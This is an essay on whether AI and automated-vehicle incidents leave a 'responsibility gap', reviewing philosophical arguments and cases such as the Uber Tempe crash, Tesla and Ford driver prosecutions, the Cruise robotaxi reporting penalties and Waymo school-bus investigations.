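# Do Investigations of AI Incidents Find Nobody to Blame?

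## The responsibility-gap thesis and how cases can test it

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be to blame, but no person meets the conditions for blame. Philosophers often use the term for harm caused by machines that act without direct human control, especially machines that learn from experience and change their behaviour. Suppose such a machine injures someone by doing something its makers never programmed and its users never ordered. The makers and users seem to have an excuse, and the machine does not seem able to deserve blame. Some philosophers conclude that as these machines spread, there will be more and more harm for which nobody is responsible. Others think that whoever chose to build, sell or switch on the machine can be at fault in the ordinary way.

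For a long time the two sides argued mainly from invented examples. Courts, regulators and public inquiries have since dealt with real ones, including crashes of automated cars, algorithms that cut off people's benefits or medical care, and deaths that families attribute to chatbots. Whether these cases support the thesis depends on how it is defined, and not all of its defenders define it the same way.

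### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" entered the debate about AI with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper begins with two conditions for blame, knowledge and control. A person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among several things to do in light of those facts.

This condition is usually applied to ordinary machines by holding the operator responsible for the results when the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual determines which case applies, because it describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house with a normal candle is himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since nobody expects candles to explode.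 Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society blames no one and bears the cost collectively.

Matthias accepted that blameless losses already occurred, but he thought learning machines were new in defeating the rule for operators and makers at once. Suppose the Mars vehicle steers itself, learns from its own camera images which terrain is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars, which was not part of the original program. Matthias gave similar examples of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor while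 an important meeting goes ahead, and a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

Matthias spent most of the paper explaining why better workmanship would not help. A conventional programmer writes every statement and can inspect it, so every error is hers. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers can only feed it test patterns and watch what comes out. Reinforcement learning removes the line between training and use, because the system keeps improving by trial and error while in use, and its creator has to permit the errors it learns from. Genetic programming, in which a simulated evolution writes the code, leaves the creator with even less control. A human supervisor often cannot step in either, because the machine has better information or works too fast. He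 did not expect people to give such machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He meant this to cover legal liability as well as moral blame.

Matthias makes two important concessions in footnotes. In one, he grants that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers, but he calls this a different point. In the other, he grants that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Much of the later criticism amounts to the claim that these two concessions undermine his thesis.

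The thesis also needs the premise that the machine itself cannot take the blame. Matthias did not argue for this, because he saw the gap as a problem about human responsibility.

### War crimes, punishment and four kinds of gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an airborne weapon, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. There was no targeting error or confusion in its orders. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried when the AI does it, and rules out the candidates one by one.

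Sparrow holds the programmers responsible only if they were negligent. Programmers who were not negligent may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the people who send it into battle take on that risk. More importantly, he argues, a system that learns can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

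Armies prefer to hold the officer who gave the order responsible. This fits existing practice, since whoever fires long-range artillery accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets differs from an inaccurate gun, because the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. In his view, the more autonomous the weapon is, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for a decision the officer didn't make.

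The only remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment requires that it suffer in a way that would move us to pity and to making amends if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, and its loss in battle would matter as a soldier's does, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Sparrow compares the machines he has in mind to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot fully answer for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

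Sparrow was writing about future weapons. He said that the weapons of his own day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Matthias wrote about machines already in development or in use, so evidence from ordinary machines bears much more directly on his version of the thesis than on Sparrow's.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, brought the argument back to everyday life. He argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. As robots cause more and more harm, people will want to punish the robots or the companies behind them, but neither will usually deserve it, so the desire for punishment will go unmet. Whether people really feel this way about machines is a question for experiments. Danaher separates this gap from a gap in compensation, which he thinks changes in liability rules or social insurance funds could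 close fairly easily. The punishment gap is harder to close because, on his view, people deserve punishment only for harm they caused intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence, and ordinary negligence is not enough. Even when a robot's makers have some link to the harm, the blame may be spread so thinly over a large team that it never matches the gravity of what happened. He fears that the public will then settle for scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

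"Responsibility" also covers more than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish these:

- a culpability gap, as when an automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented;
- a moral accountability gap, as when a doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system;
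- a public accountability gap, when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency because the real discretion has moved to programmers and private contractors;
- an active responsibility gap, when engineers or managers do not see, or do not care about, their duty to prevent harm.

Matthias meant only the culpability gap, which is also the only one of the four that findings of fault can test. The other three can exist even when people are to blame. For example, an agency that cannot explain its decisions may be culpable for buying a system it could not explain.

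Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies had long produced it through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute a little to an outcome that it is difficult to blame any one of them. If a case ends with no one to blame, the reason may therefore lie more in the organisation than in the machine.

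### The replies

The most common reply is that somebody decided to release the machine, even if nobody controlled what it did at the moment of harm. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue along these lines in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either the harm is blameless, or designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. According to Da Silva's survey of the debate, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Johannes Himmelreich argued similarly in 2019 that all or most of the supposed gap cases, properly described, contain particular people with enough control to be fully responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing well that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, is culpable for that decision, and so is the head of a road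 safety agency who allows it. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in it.

Danaher anticipated this objection. He answers that if releasing any highly autonomous machine counts as reckless, we treat its makers more harshly than the makers of other useful devices, and we punish them for machine behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. This answer has some force, because tracing blame back to the release works only if the release was itself wrong. Releasing a product is not wrong just because it will one day hurt somebody, or it would be wrong to sell cars.

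What critics need, then, is an account of when a release is wrong, and they find it in negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. Negligence does not require anyone to foresee the particular accident. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict with any precision, and who makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and the vehicle's unpredictability does not help her. If anything it was a reason to take more care. Sparrow had already conceded as much for negligent designers. Königs infers that gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and this leaves defenders of the thesis with an awkward choice. They can say that a machine's autonomy excuses even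 careless people, which is hard to believe. Or they can specify the cases in which careful people escape blame because the machine was autonomous, and Königs thinks that nobody has done so. (Da Silva counts him among those who deny that there are gaps with AI. That is too strong, since Königs repeatedly declines to rule them out.)

This point weakens Matthias's own examples. A designer can foresee that a robot pet which experiments with its own gait in a family home may run into someone, and can limit its speed, even though the maker could not have known that this robot would gallop into this child. Negligence law has never required a guarantee, so Matthias's objection that statistics give none is beside the point.

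Another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, holds up better. Its designers let it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient with a false diagnosis is harmed, and the designers seem to have done nothing wrong. But it is doubtful that anyone *ought* to be to blame, any more than for a conventional test that sometimes errs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar point about bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse although everybody took all reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is culpable.

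Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, which is whether anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. If the experts set it themselves, they may honestly believe they did everything one could reasonably expect, while a well-informed outsider disagrees. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on professional opinion. This is probably the strongest argument for the thesis. A standard of care develops from experience with failures, so the first accident of a new kind is the most likely to involve careful people and a harm nobody is to blame for. By the fifth such accident, the lack of a standard is a weak excuse.

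Another reply is that individual people are not the only ones who can be culpable. Philip Pettit's example, which Da Silva retells, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel on March 6, 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. Pettit argues that the company itself can be responsible, over and above its staff. If he is right, many apparent gaps close, because there is usually a company behind the machine. Christian List has extended the idea to AI systems. Where a system cannot meet the conditions for responsibility, he would require someone to accept liability for it as a second-best solution.

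Da Silva cautions that the blame individuals and a company can bear together may still be less than the harm seems to call for, and that a company cannot suffer the retribution some victims want because it feels no pain. Danaher similarly observes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines for banks and called for individual bankers to be punished.

Daniel Tigard, again in Da Silva's summary, argued in 2021 that blame is only one of the practices that make up responsibility, and that giving reasons to those affected can deal with some apparent gaps. Giving reasons helps with the accountability gaps above but does less for culpability, because an explanation of how the harm came about may persuade the victim that somebody should be punished for it.

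Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "gap". Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do not count a blameless harm as one. Königs is willing to, and considers such gaps fairly innocuous because careless people can still be blamed and so still have an incentive to take care. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome, because it can be better to let a machine make a tragic choice than to burden a person with it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be split in two.

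Cases can still be informative without settling what counts as a responsibility gap. We can ask whether there was harm, whether everyone involved took reasonable care, and whether nobody was at fault. If all three are true, we call the case a true gap, which is what Matthias's argument leads us to expect. Whether it is also a responsibility gap depends on whether someone *ought* to have been to blame, and no court can settle that.

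### A strong claim and a weak one

Königs complains that the literature is unclear on whether responsibility gaps always arise or only in some circumstances. The complaint is fair, and the difference determines what counts as evidence. The strong claim is that learning machines always leave nobody to blame for the harm they do, while the weak claim is that this will happen in some cases. Matthias seems to make the strong claim when he writes that a maker is "in principle" unable to predict what such a machine will do, but his conclusion covers only an increasing class of actions. Danaher calls his own claim modest. He says it will sometimes be right to blame the makers, but that doing so will get harder as machines become more autonomous.

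One sound case would refute the strong claim that a responsibility gap always arises. In such a case, a learning machine did something that nobody ordered or predicted, but investigators showed that a particular person or firm knew of the danger, or should have known, and neglected it. A long run of these cases would also refute the weaker claim that a gap usually arises. A defender could answer that the machine was not autonomous enough to count, as Sparrow did for the weapons of 2007. That answer is legitimate, but each use of it narrows the thesis, until it no longer applies to any machine that people use.

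The weak claim is much safer, because a single true gap establishes it and no number of blameworthy companies can strictly refute it. Finding many blameworthy companies can only suggest that true gaps are rare, and this evidence is stronger if the cases weren't chosen because they looked suspicious. A true gap also requires more than a blameless harm. Königs requires that nobody be to blame because the machine is autonomous, which rules out a harm that would have been just as blameless with a conventional machine. To be of much interest, the claim has to be that learning machines cause blameless harm more often than bridges and ferries do, or cause a worse kind.

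Danaher's version needs a separate test. He thinks mere negligence is not enough to justify retribution, so civil judgments against companies, however many, would not close his retribution gap. Convictions of individuals would count against it, provided that they rested on intent, recklessness or gross negligence and that the people convicted deserved them.

### Fault and payment in law

Legal findings are the main evidence, and lawyers distinguish things that philosophers often treat as one. An invented example can illustrate all of these distinctions. A supermarket buys a floor-cleaning robot that learns its own routes. The robot takes a shortcut at speed through a busy aisle, knocks over a shopper and breaks her hip. The company that built the robot is the developer, and the supermarket, which uses it, is the deployer. Neither told the robot to take the shortcut.

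Suppose the store manager had seen the robot narrowly miss two customers that week and kept it running. He would be culpable, meaning that he deserves blame, because he knowingly did wrong or failed to take due care. To prove negligence, the shopper's lawyer would typically have to show that the supermarket owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard. Many courts tie that standard to what the defendant could reasonably foresee. According to Danaher, the legal scholar Ryan Calo worries that learning machines will do things no maker could foresee, so victims will lose their cases. How serious this problem is depends on how the event is described. Anyone could foresee that a heavy machine moving among shoppers might hit one, even though nobody could have foreseen that particular shortcut.

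Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without culpability. Under vicarious liability, if an employee carelessly set the robot's speed too high, the supermarket may have to pay for the mistake even though its directors did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, the shopper need not prove negligence. If the robot left the factory with a faulty sensor, the developer may have to compensate her for the harm the defect caused, no matter how careful the developer was.

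Strict liability can close a compensation gap without settling whether anyone is to blame. Da Silva points out that if the person the law holds liable is not genuinely responsible, the gap in moral responsibility remains.

Criminal courts generally require more than civil courts do. For serious offences, they usually require proof of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and in common-law countries that proof must be beyond reasonable doubt. Safety boards investigate accidents to prevent future ones. Their finding of "probable cause" states why an accident happened and is not a finding of legal fault.

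### Six ways a case can end

From the robot's collision the story can go on in six ways.

| Outcome | What it means | With the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fault found and penalised | Investigators or a court identify a party at fault, and that party pays or undergoes punishment | A court finds the supermarket negligent and awards the shopper damages |
| Enforcement gap | An identified party was at fault but suffered no penalty | An inspector finds the supermarket careless, and nothing follows |
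| Misplaced blame | Blame falls on a person who had less control over the harm than others who escape it | The attendant who had to watch six robots at once loses her job, and the managers who gave her six keep theirs |
| Payment without a finding of fault | Someone pays, under strict liability or in a settlement, and nobody establishes fault | The developer pays the shopper and admits nothing |
| Evidence gap | Somebody may be at fault, but nobody can prove it or identify the wrongdoer | The robot's records from that afternoon no longer exist |
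| True gap | There was harm, everyone involved took reasonable care, and nobody is at fault | Developer, supermarket and attendant all tested, warned and watched as they should, and the robot still did something that no reasonable check would have caught |

Only a true gap directly supports the thesis. A case in which someone was found at fault and penalised counts against the strong claim. So does an enforcement gap, in which somebody was to blame but went unpunished because of failures by prosecutors or regulators, or flaws in the law. An enforcement gap can look like a responsibility gap to the victim, who sees that nobody has suffered any consequence.

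A person who takes misplaced blame may well have done something wrong. The attendant, for example, may have been looking at her phone. The blame is misplaced because others had more control over the harm and escaped blame. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a typical example, in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled. A single case can also have several outcomes, such as a penalty for one party and none for another that was equally at fault.

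The hardest distinction to draw is between an evidence gap and a true gap, because investigators find no culprit in either case. Their failure to find one is good evidence of a true gap if they had the records, the test results and the staff's testimony and still found that everyone had acted with reasonable care, but it shows very little if the developer withheld the records. Learning systems make the two gaps harder to tell apart, because their opacity can itself prevent anyone from reconstructing what went wrong. A defender of the thesis may fairly count that among the drawbacks of AI, but Matthias argued that makers and operators are not at fault, not merely that their fault is hard to prove.

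### Limits of the test

Court cases are not a random sample of incidents. People sue, and prosecutors bring charges, when they suspect that someone was at fault and think they can prove it. If the cleaning robot's victim learns that everyone behaved impeccably, she will probably never find a lawyer, and her case will not appear in the law reports. True gaps are therefore likely to be under-represented among court cases, perhaps badly. A hundred judgments that all find fault would refute the strong claim but provide little evidence of how often the weak one comes true. Investigations prompted by the harm itself, whoever may be at fault, are better evidence of that frequency, and so are databases that record incidents whether or not anybody sued.

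Hindsight also pushes investigators toward finding fault. After an accident, they go through old emails and test reports and find the warning that somebody ignored, but they seldom count the similar warnings that came to nothing. Some findings of negligence may therefore blame people for missing what looks obvious only afterwards. A defender of the thesis can fairly ask, in each case, what the defendants knew at the time.

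Many cases settle, and so leave public view, before anyone decides who was to blame. A company may settle because it knows it was careless, because a trial would cost more than the payment, or because it wants to keep its documents out of the newspapers. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. A settlement therefore shows that the victim got money, but it is not evidence for or against the responsibility-gap thesis.

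Finally, legal fault is not the same as moral blame. The law may penalise an operator whom few people would blame much, or acquit an executive whom nearly everyone would blame, because the proof fell short or no offence covers what the executive did. A verdict of negligence against a company does not settle whether anyone in it was culpable, which is the question that divides Pettit from his critics. The verdict is usually weaker evidence of culpability than the facts behind it, namely who knew of the danger, when they knew, and what they could reasonably have done about it.

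## Criminal charges and regulators' penalties after crashes

A safety board can name the cause of a crash, but it must leave charges and fines to prosecutors and regulators. In the best-known American cases involving a partly automated car with a person at the wheel, prosecutors charged that person and not the manufacturer. When the car had no driver, authorities could pursue only a company, and the largest penalties so far were for what the company told regulators after the crash.

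### Three drivers

Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors dealt with the company first. Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had a potential conflict of interest, so Yavapai County took the case. In March 2019 its attorney's office wrote in a letter that it had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". According to Wamsley (2019), in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, the decision left room for charges against individual managers or employees. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that the letter did not exonerate Uber or show much about developers' liability in later crashes.

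Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so Vasquez formally admitted to recklessness, a worse state of mind than negligence, in return for a lighter conviction. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

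Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot in December 2019 when his Model S left a freeway in a Los Angeles suburb, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Autopilot is a partial automation system, which steers and controls the car's speed but needs a human driver to watch the road. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which such a system was in use. He pleaded not guilty but later changed his plea to no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence.

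The driver could have gone to prison for more than seven years. The judge instead gave him two years of probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. His sentence also included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. In December 2023, he was ordered to pay the victims' families a little over $23,000. On the same day, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention while Autopilot is on, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023).

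Lorena Ochoa, the widow of one victim, thought that both Aziz Riad and Tesla had got off too lightly. Walker Smith was more torn. In Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023), he accepts that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but also that nothing suggested Aziz Riad meant to kill anyone.

The case against Dimple Patel is still open. Her Ford Mustang Mach-E was running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, when it hit a stationary car on a Philadelphia highway in March 2024, and two people died. The charges include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E*. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that the case had no trial date.

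Patel's lawyer has pointed out that Pennsylvania law requires proof that her intoxication caused the deaths, according to KVIA's *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E* (2024). This is seldom hard to show in an ordinary drunk-driving case, but here the defence could argue that the car was steering and also failed to brake. A prosecutor would presumably answer that the driver still had to watch for stopped cars, and that drinking made her worse at it.

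### Were the drivers moral crumple zones?

Madeleine Elish took the phrase "moral crumple zone" from car design, where the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a collision and protect the people inside. In the accidents she studied, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, operators had to take charge of a highly automated system in an emergency, with a poor understanding of what it was doing.

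Arguments about crashes tend to treat "she deserved it" and "she was a scapegoat" as opposites, but a driver can be both.

Vasquez comes closest to Elish's description. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and had given the car no way to alert her, as Wamsley describes. Uber had also left her alone with the dull job of watching a machine that mostly drove well. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was plenty of time for an attentive driver to react, but that doesn't show what a person could have seen on a dark street. The Yavapai prosecutors wanted an expert to study the video of the collision for this reason.

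Police and Vasquez's lawyers also disagreed about what she was looking at. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, her employer had supplied the distraction. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the dispute.

Vasquez deserved some blame, since her job was to watch the road and she wasn't doing it. The blame was also misplaced, because Uber's managers decided how the car would brake, whether it would warn her and how many people sat in it, and none of them faced a charge. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named Vasquez's inattention as the main cause, but it also cited failings at Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's family but escaped the public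 judgment that a criminal case delivers.

Aziz Riad fits the description less well. He was driving a car on sale to the public. Nobody had assigned him to supervise an experimental machine or switched off a safety system he needed to do the job. He let the car go through a red light at 74 mph, and a Tesla engineer testified that no one had applied the brakes. Tesla also had some control over the harm. Autopilot worked on local streets, and Claims Journal reports that Walker Smith and others had for years urged Tesla to limit it to freeways and to improve a monitoring system that let drivers "check out". A lawyer for one of the families said that limiting Autopilot to freeways would likely have prevented the crash. Aziz Riad seems to deserve his blame, and Tesla's part in the deaths was left to the civil courts.

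Patel would hardly fit at all if the prosecution proves its case, because driving drunk is wrong in any car. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* attributes the crash mainly to her drinking and distraction, and partly to Ford, whose system let her speed through a work zone. An attentive driver could have avoided the stopped cars, but not easily, which counts slightly in her favour. A driver just ahead of her saw them and swerved around them, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

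There was someone to blame for each of these crashes. But they are not a hard test of the responsibility-gap thesis, because each car had a human whose job was to catch its mistakes, and Matthias's puzzle is about machines that no one can supervise well enough. The cases are relevant to Danaher's retribution gap, which only intent, recklessness or gross negligence can fill. Both convictions were for such offences, although each came from a plea bargain and neither sent anyone to prison. If people want retribution for such deaths, as Danaher expects, Ochoa's reaction suggests that convicting the driver may not satisfy them.

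### The Cruise robotaxi

A car with no one at the wheel is a better test. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk against a red light and paused in the path of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and drove off. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped.

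After stopping, the car moved again. According to Fortune (2024), its software had classified the accident as a side impact and had not detected the person underneath, so the car tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. She was severely injured.

In their report, police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault" for failing to yield and for fleeing, and they also cited the injured woman. A human was therefore to blame for the first collision, but the dragging was a separate harm that the Nissan's driver had no control over.

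Most of what is public about the next day comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the report with California's utilities commission. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a director told colleagues in a company-wide channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met regulators that day. Senior executives had spent the night focused on early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision and left out the Nissan.

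In the meetings, Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the drag aloud. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. That afternoon Cruise sent a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's rules required the report to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left out the drag. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the written account then or in a follow-up report ten days after the accident.

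Federal authorities punished Cruise for these omissions. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, according to Chapman (2024) in *NHTSA*. It also had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet the agency every quarter. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution for three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

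Both penalties were for leaving the drag out of Cruise's first report, not for the way the car drove. If Cruise had included one accurate sentence about it, there would have been no grounds for either penalty, though the woman's injuries would have been the same. *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation* (Liedtke, 2024) reported that California's utilities commission was also pursuing Cruise over what it had left out.

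The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) came closer to judging the driving. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. It too complained that Cruise had concealed the drag, but it also said that the cars were a danger to the public. But a suspension protects other road users and does not require anyone to decide whether the engineers were careless.

The law firm and the prosecutors disagree about intent. Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later Cruise admitted to a crime that requires intent. Both could just about be right, because an executive may want to influence an investigation by keeping attention on the Nissan without wanting to hide the drag. I would give more weight to the admission,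 although companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial. The law firm was working for the companies under investigation, relied heavily on their employees' memories and did not interview the regulators.

Cruise replaced its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. The employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there, which prosecutors counted in the company's favour. Their agreement with Cruise included no charges against individuals.

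No authority made a finding of negligence about the drag itself. Quinn Emanuel had no mandate to judge the safety of the cars, and the federal penalties did not depend on it. The lack of a finding does not show that everyone took reasonable care. An engineer can foresee that a person whom a car has just run over may be underneath it, even without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. The recall suggests that a remedy was available, although it does not show that a careful company would have thought of it earlier. The drag looks like a true gap in responsibility only because nobody with the power to rule on negligence had to do so.

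### Waymo, school buses and a child in Santa Monica

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been under investigation for passing stopped school buses, which is illegal in the US while the bus's red lights are flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

Waymo acknowledged that a software issue had contributed, and updated its cars on November 17, 2025. It said it believed the cars now performed better than human drivers in such situations. The district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, Waymo formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for the update they had already received.

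On January 12, 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside correctly stopped for an Austin school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These facts come from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. Nobody was hurt.

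The agent gave a wrong answer to a simple question, but Waymo chose to let one word from a person in another state override a car that had already stopped. Whether the agent is another moral crumple zone depends on details the NTSB has not yet published, such as what the agent could see and how long they had to reply. According to School Bus Fleet, a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use these remote workers.

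The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo could plausibly say that it had not foreseen the first of these failures, but it can't say that about the later ones. If a child is hurt in the same way, what the company knew will be the obvious place to look for fault.

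Waymo's crash in Santa Monica, California, is a better candidate for a true gap. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near an elementary school and hurried across the street between two queued vehicles. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her. The speed limit was 25 mph, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, so the known human role began only after the impact.

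On those facts, it may be that nobody did anything wrong, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone, while parents were dropping off their children, and the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA opened its own investigation. Even if both clear Waymo, the case may not support the thesis much. A blameless human driver can also hit a child who runs out from between two cars, and Königs's version of the gap requires that people escape blame *because* the machine was autonomous.

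Someone else can be at fault even when the robotaxi did nothing wrong. In August 2026 a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, by the company's account, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). In the Uber, Ford and Cruise crashes, too, investigators found that somebody had failed.

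### Tickets for a car without a driver

Police face a less serious version of this problem with traffic violations. A ticket for a moving violation normally goes to the driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no one to ticket, so they could only contact the company.

This also limits what we can learn from police records. After the Cruise crash, officers cited the two humans involved, the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian. They did not ticket the robotaxi, but that is weak evidence that it drove properly, because California had no ordinary procedure for ticketing it.

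In the San Bruno U-turn case, everyone knew which company was operating the car, but the law did not specify what police should do. Legislatures can close this enforcement gap without settling any philosophical question. Texas did so in 2017 by treating the owner of an automated driving system as the operator under traffic law.

California responded with AB 1777, a 2024 law whose main provisions took effect on July 1, 2026. It allows an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice is milder than a ticket because it carries no automatic fine. Its effect depends on how the DMV responds, and the DMV's main enforcement power is to restrict or suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise.

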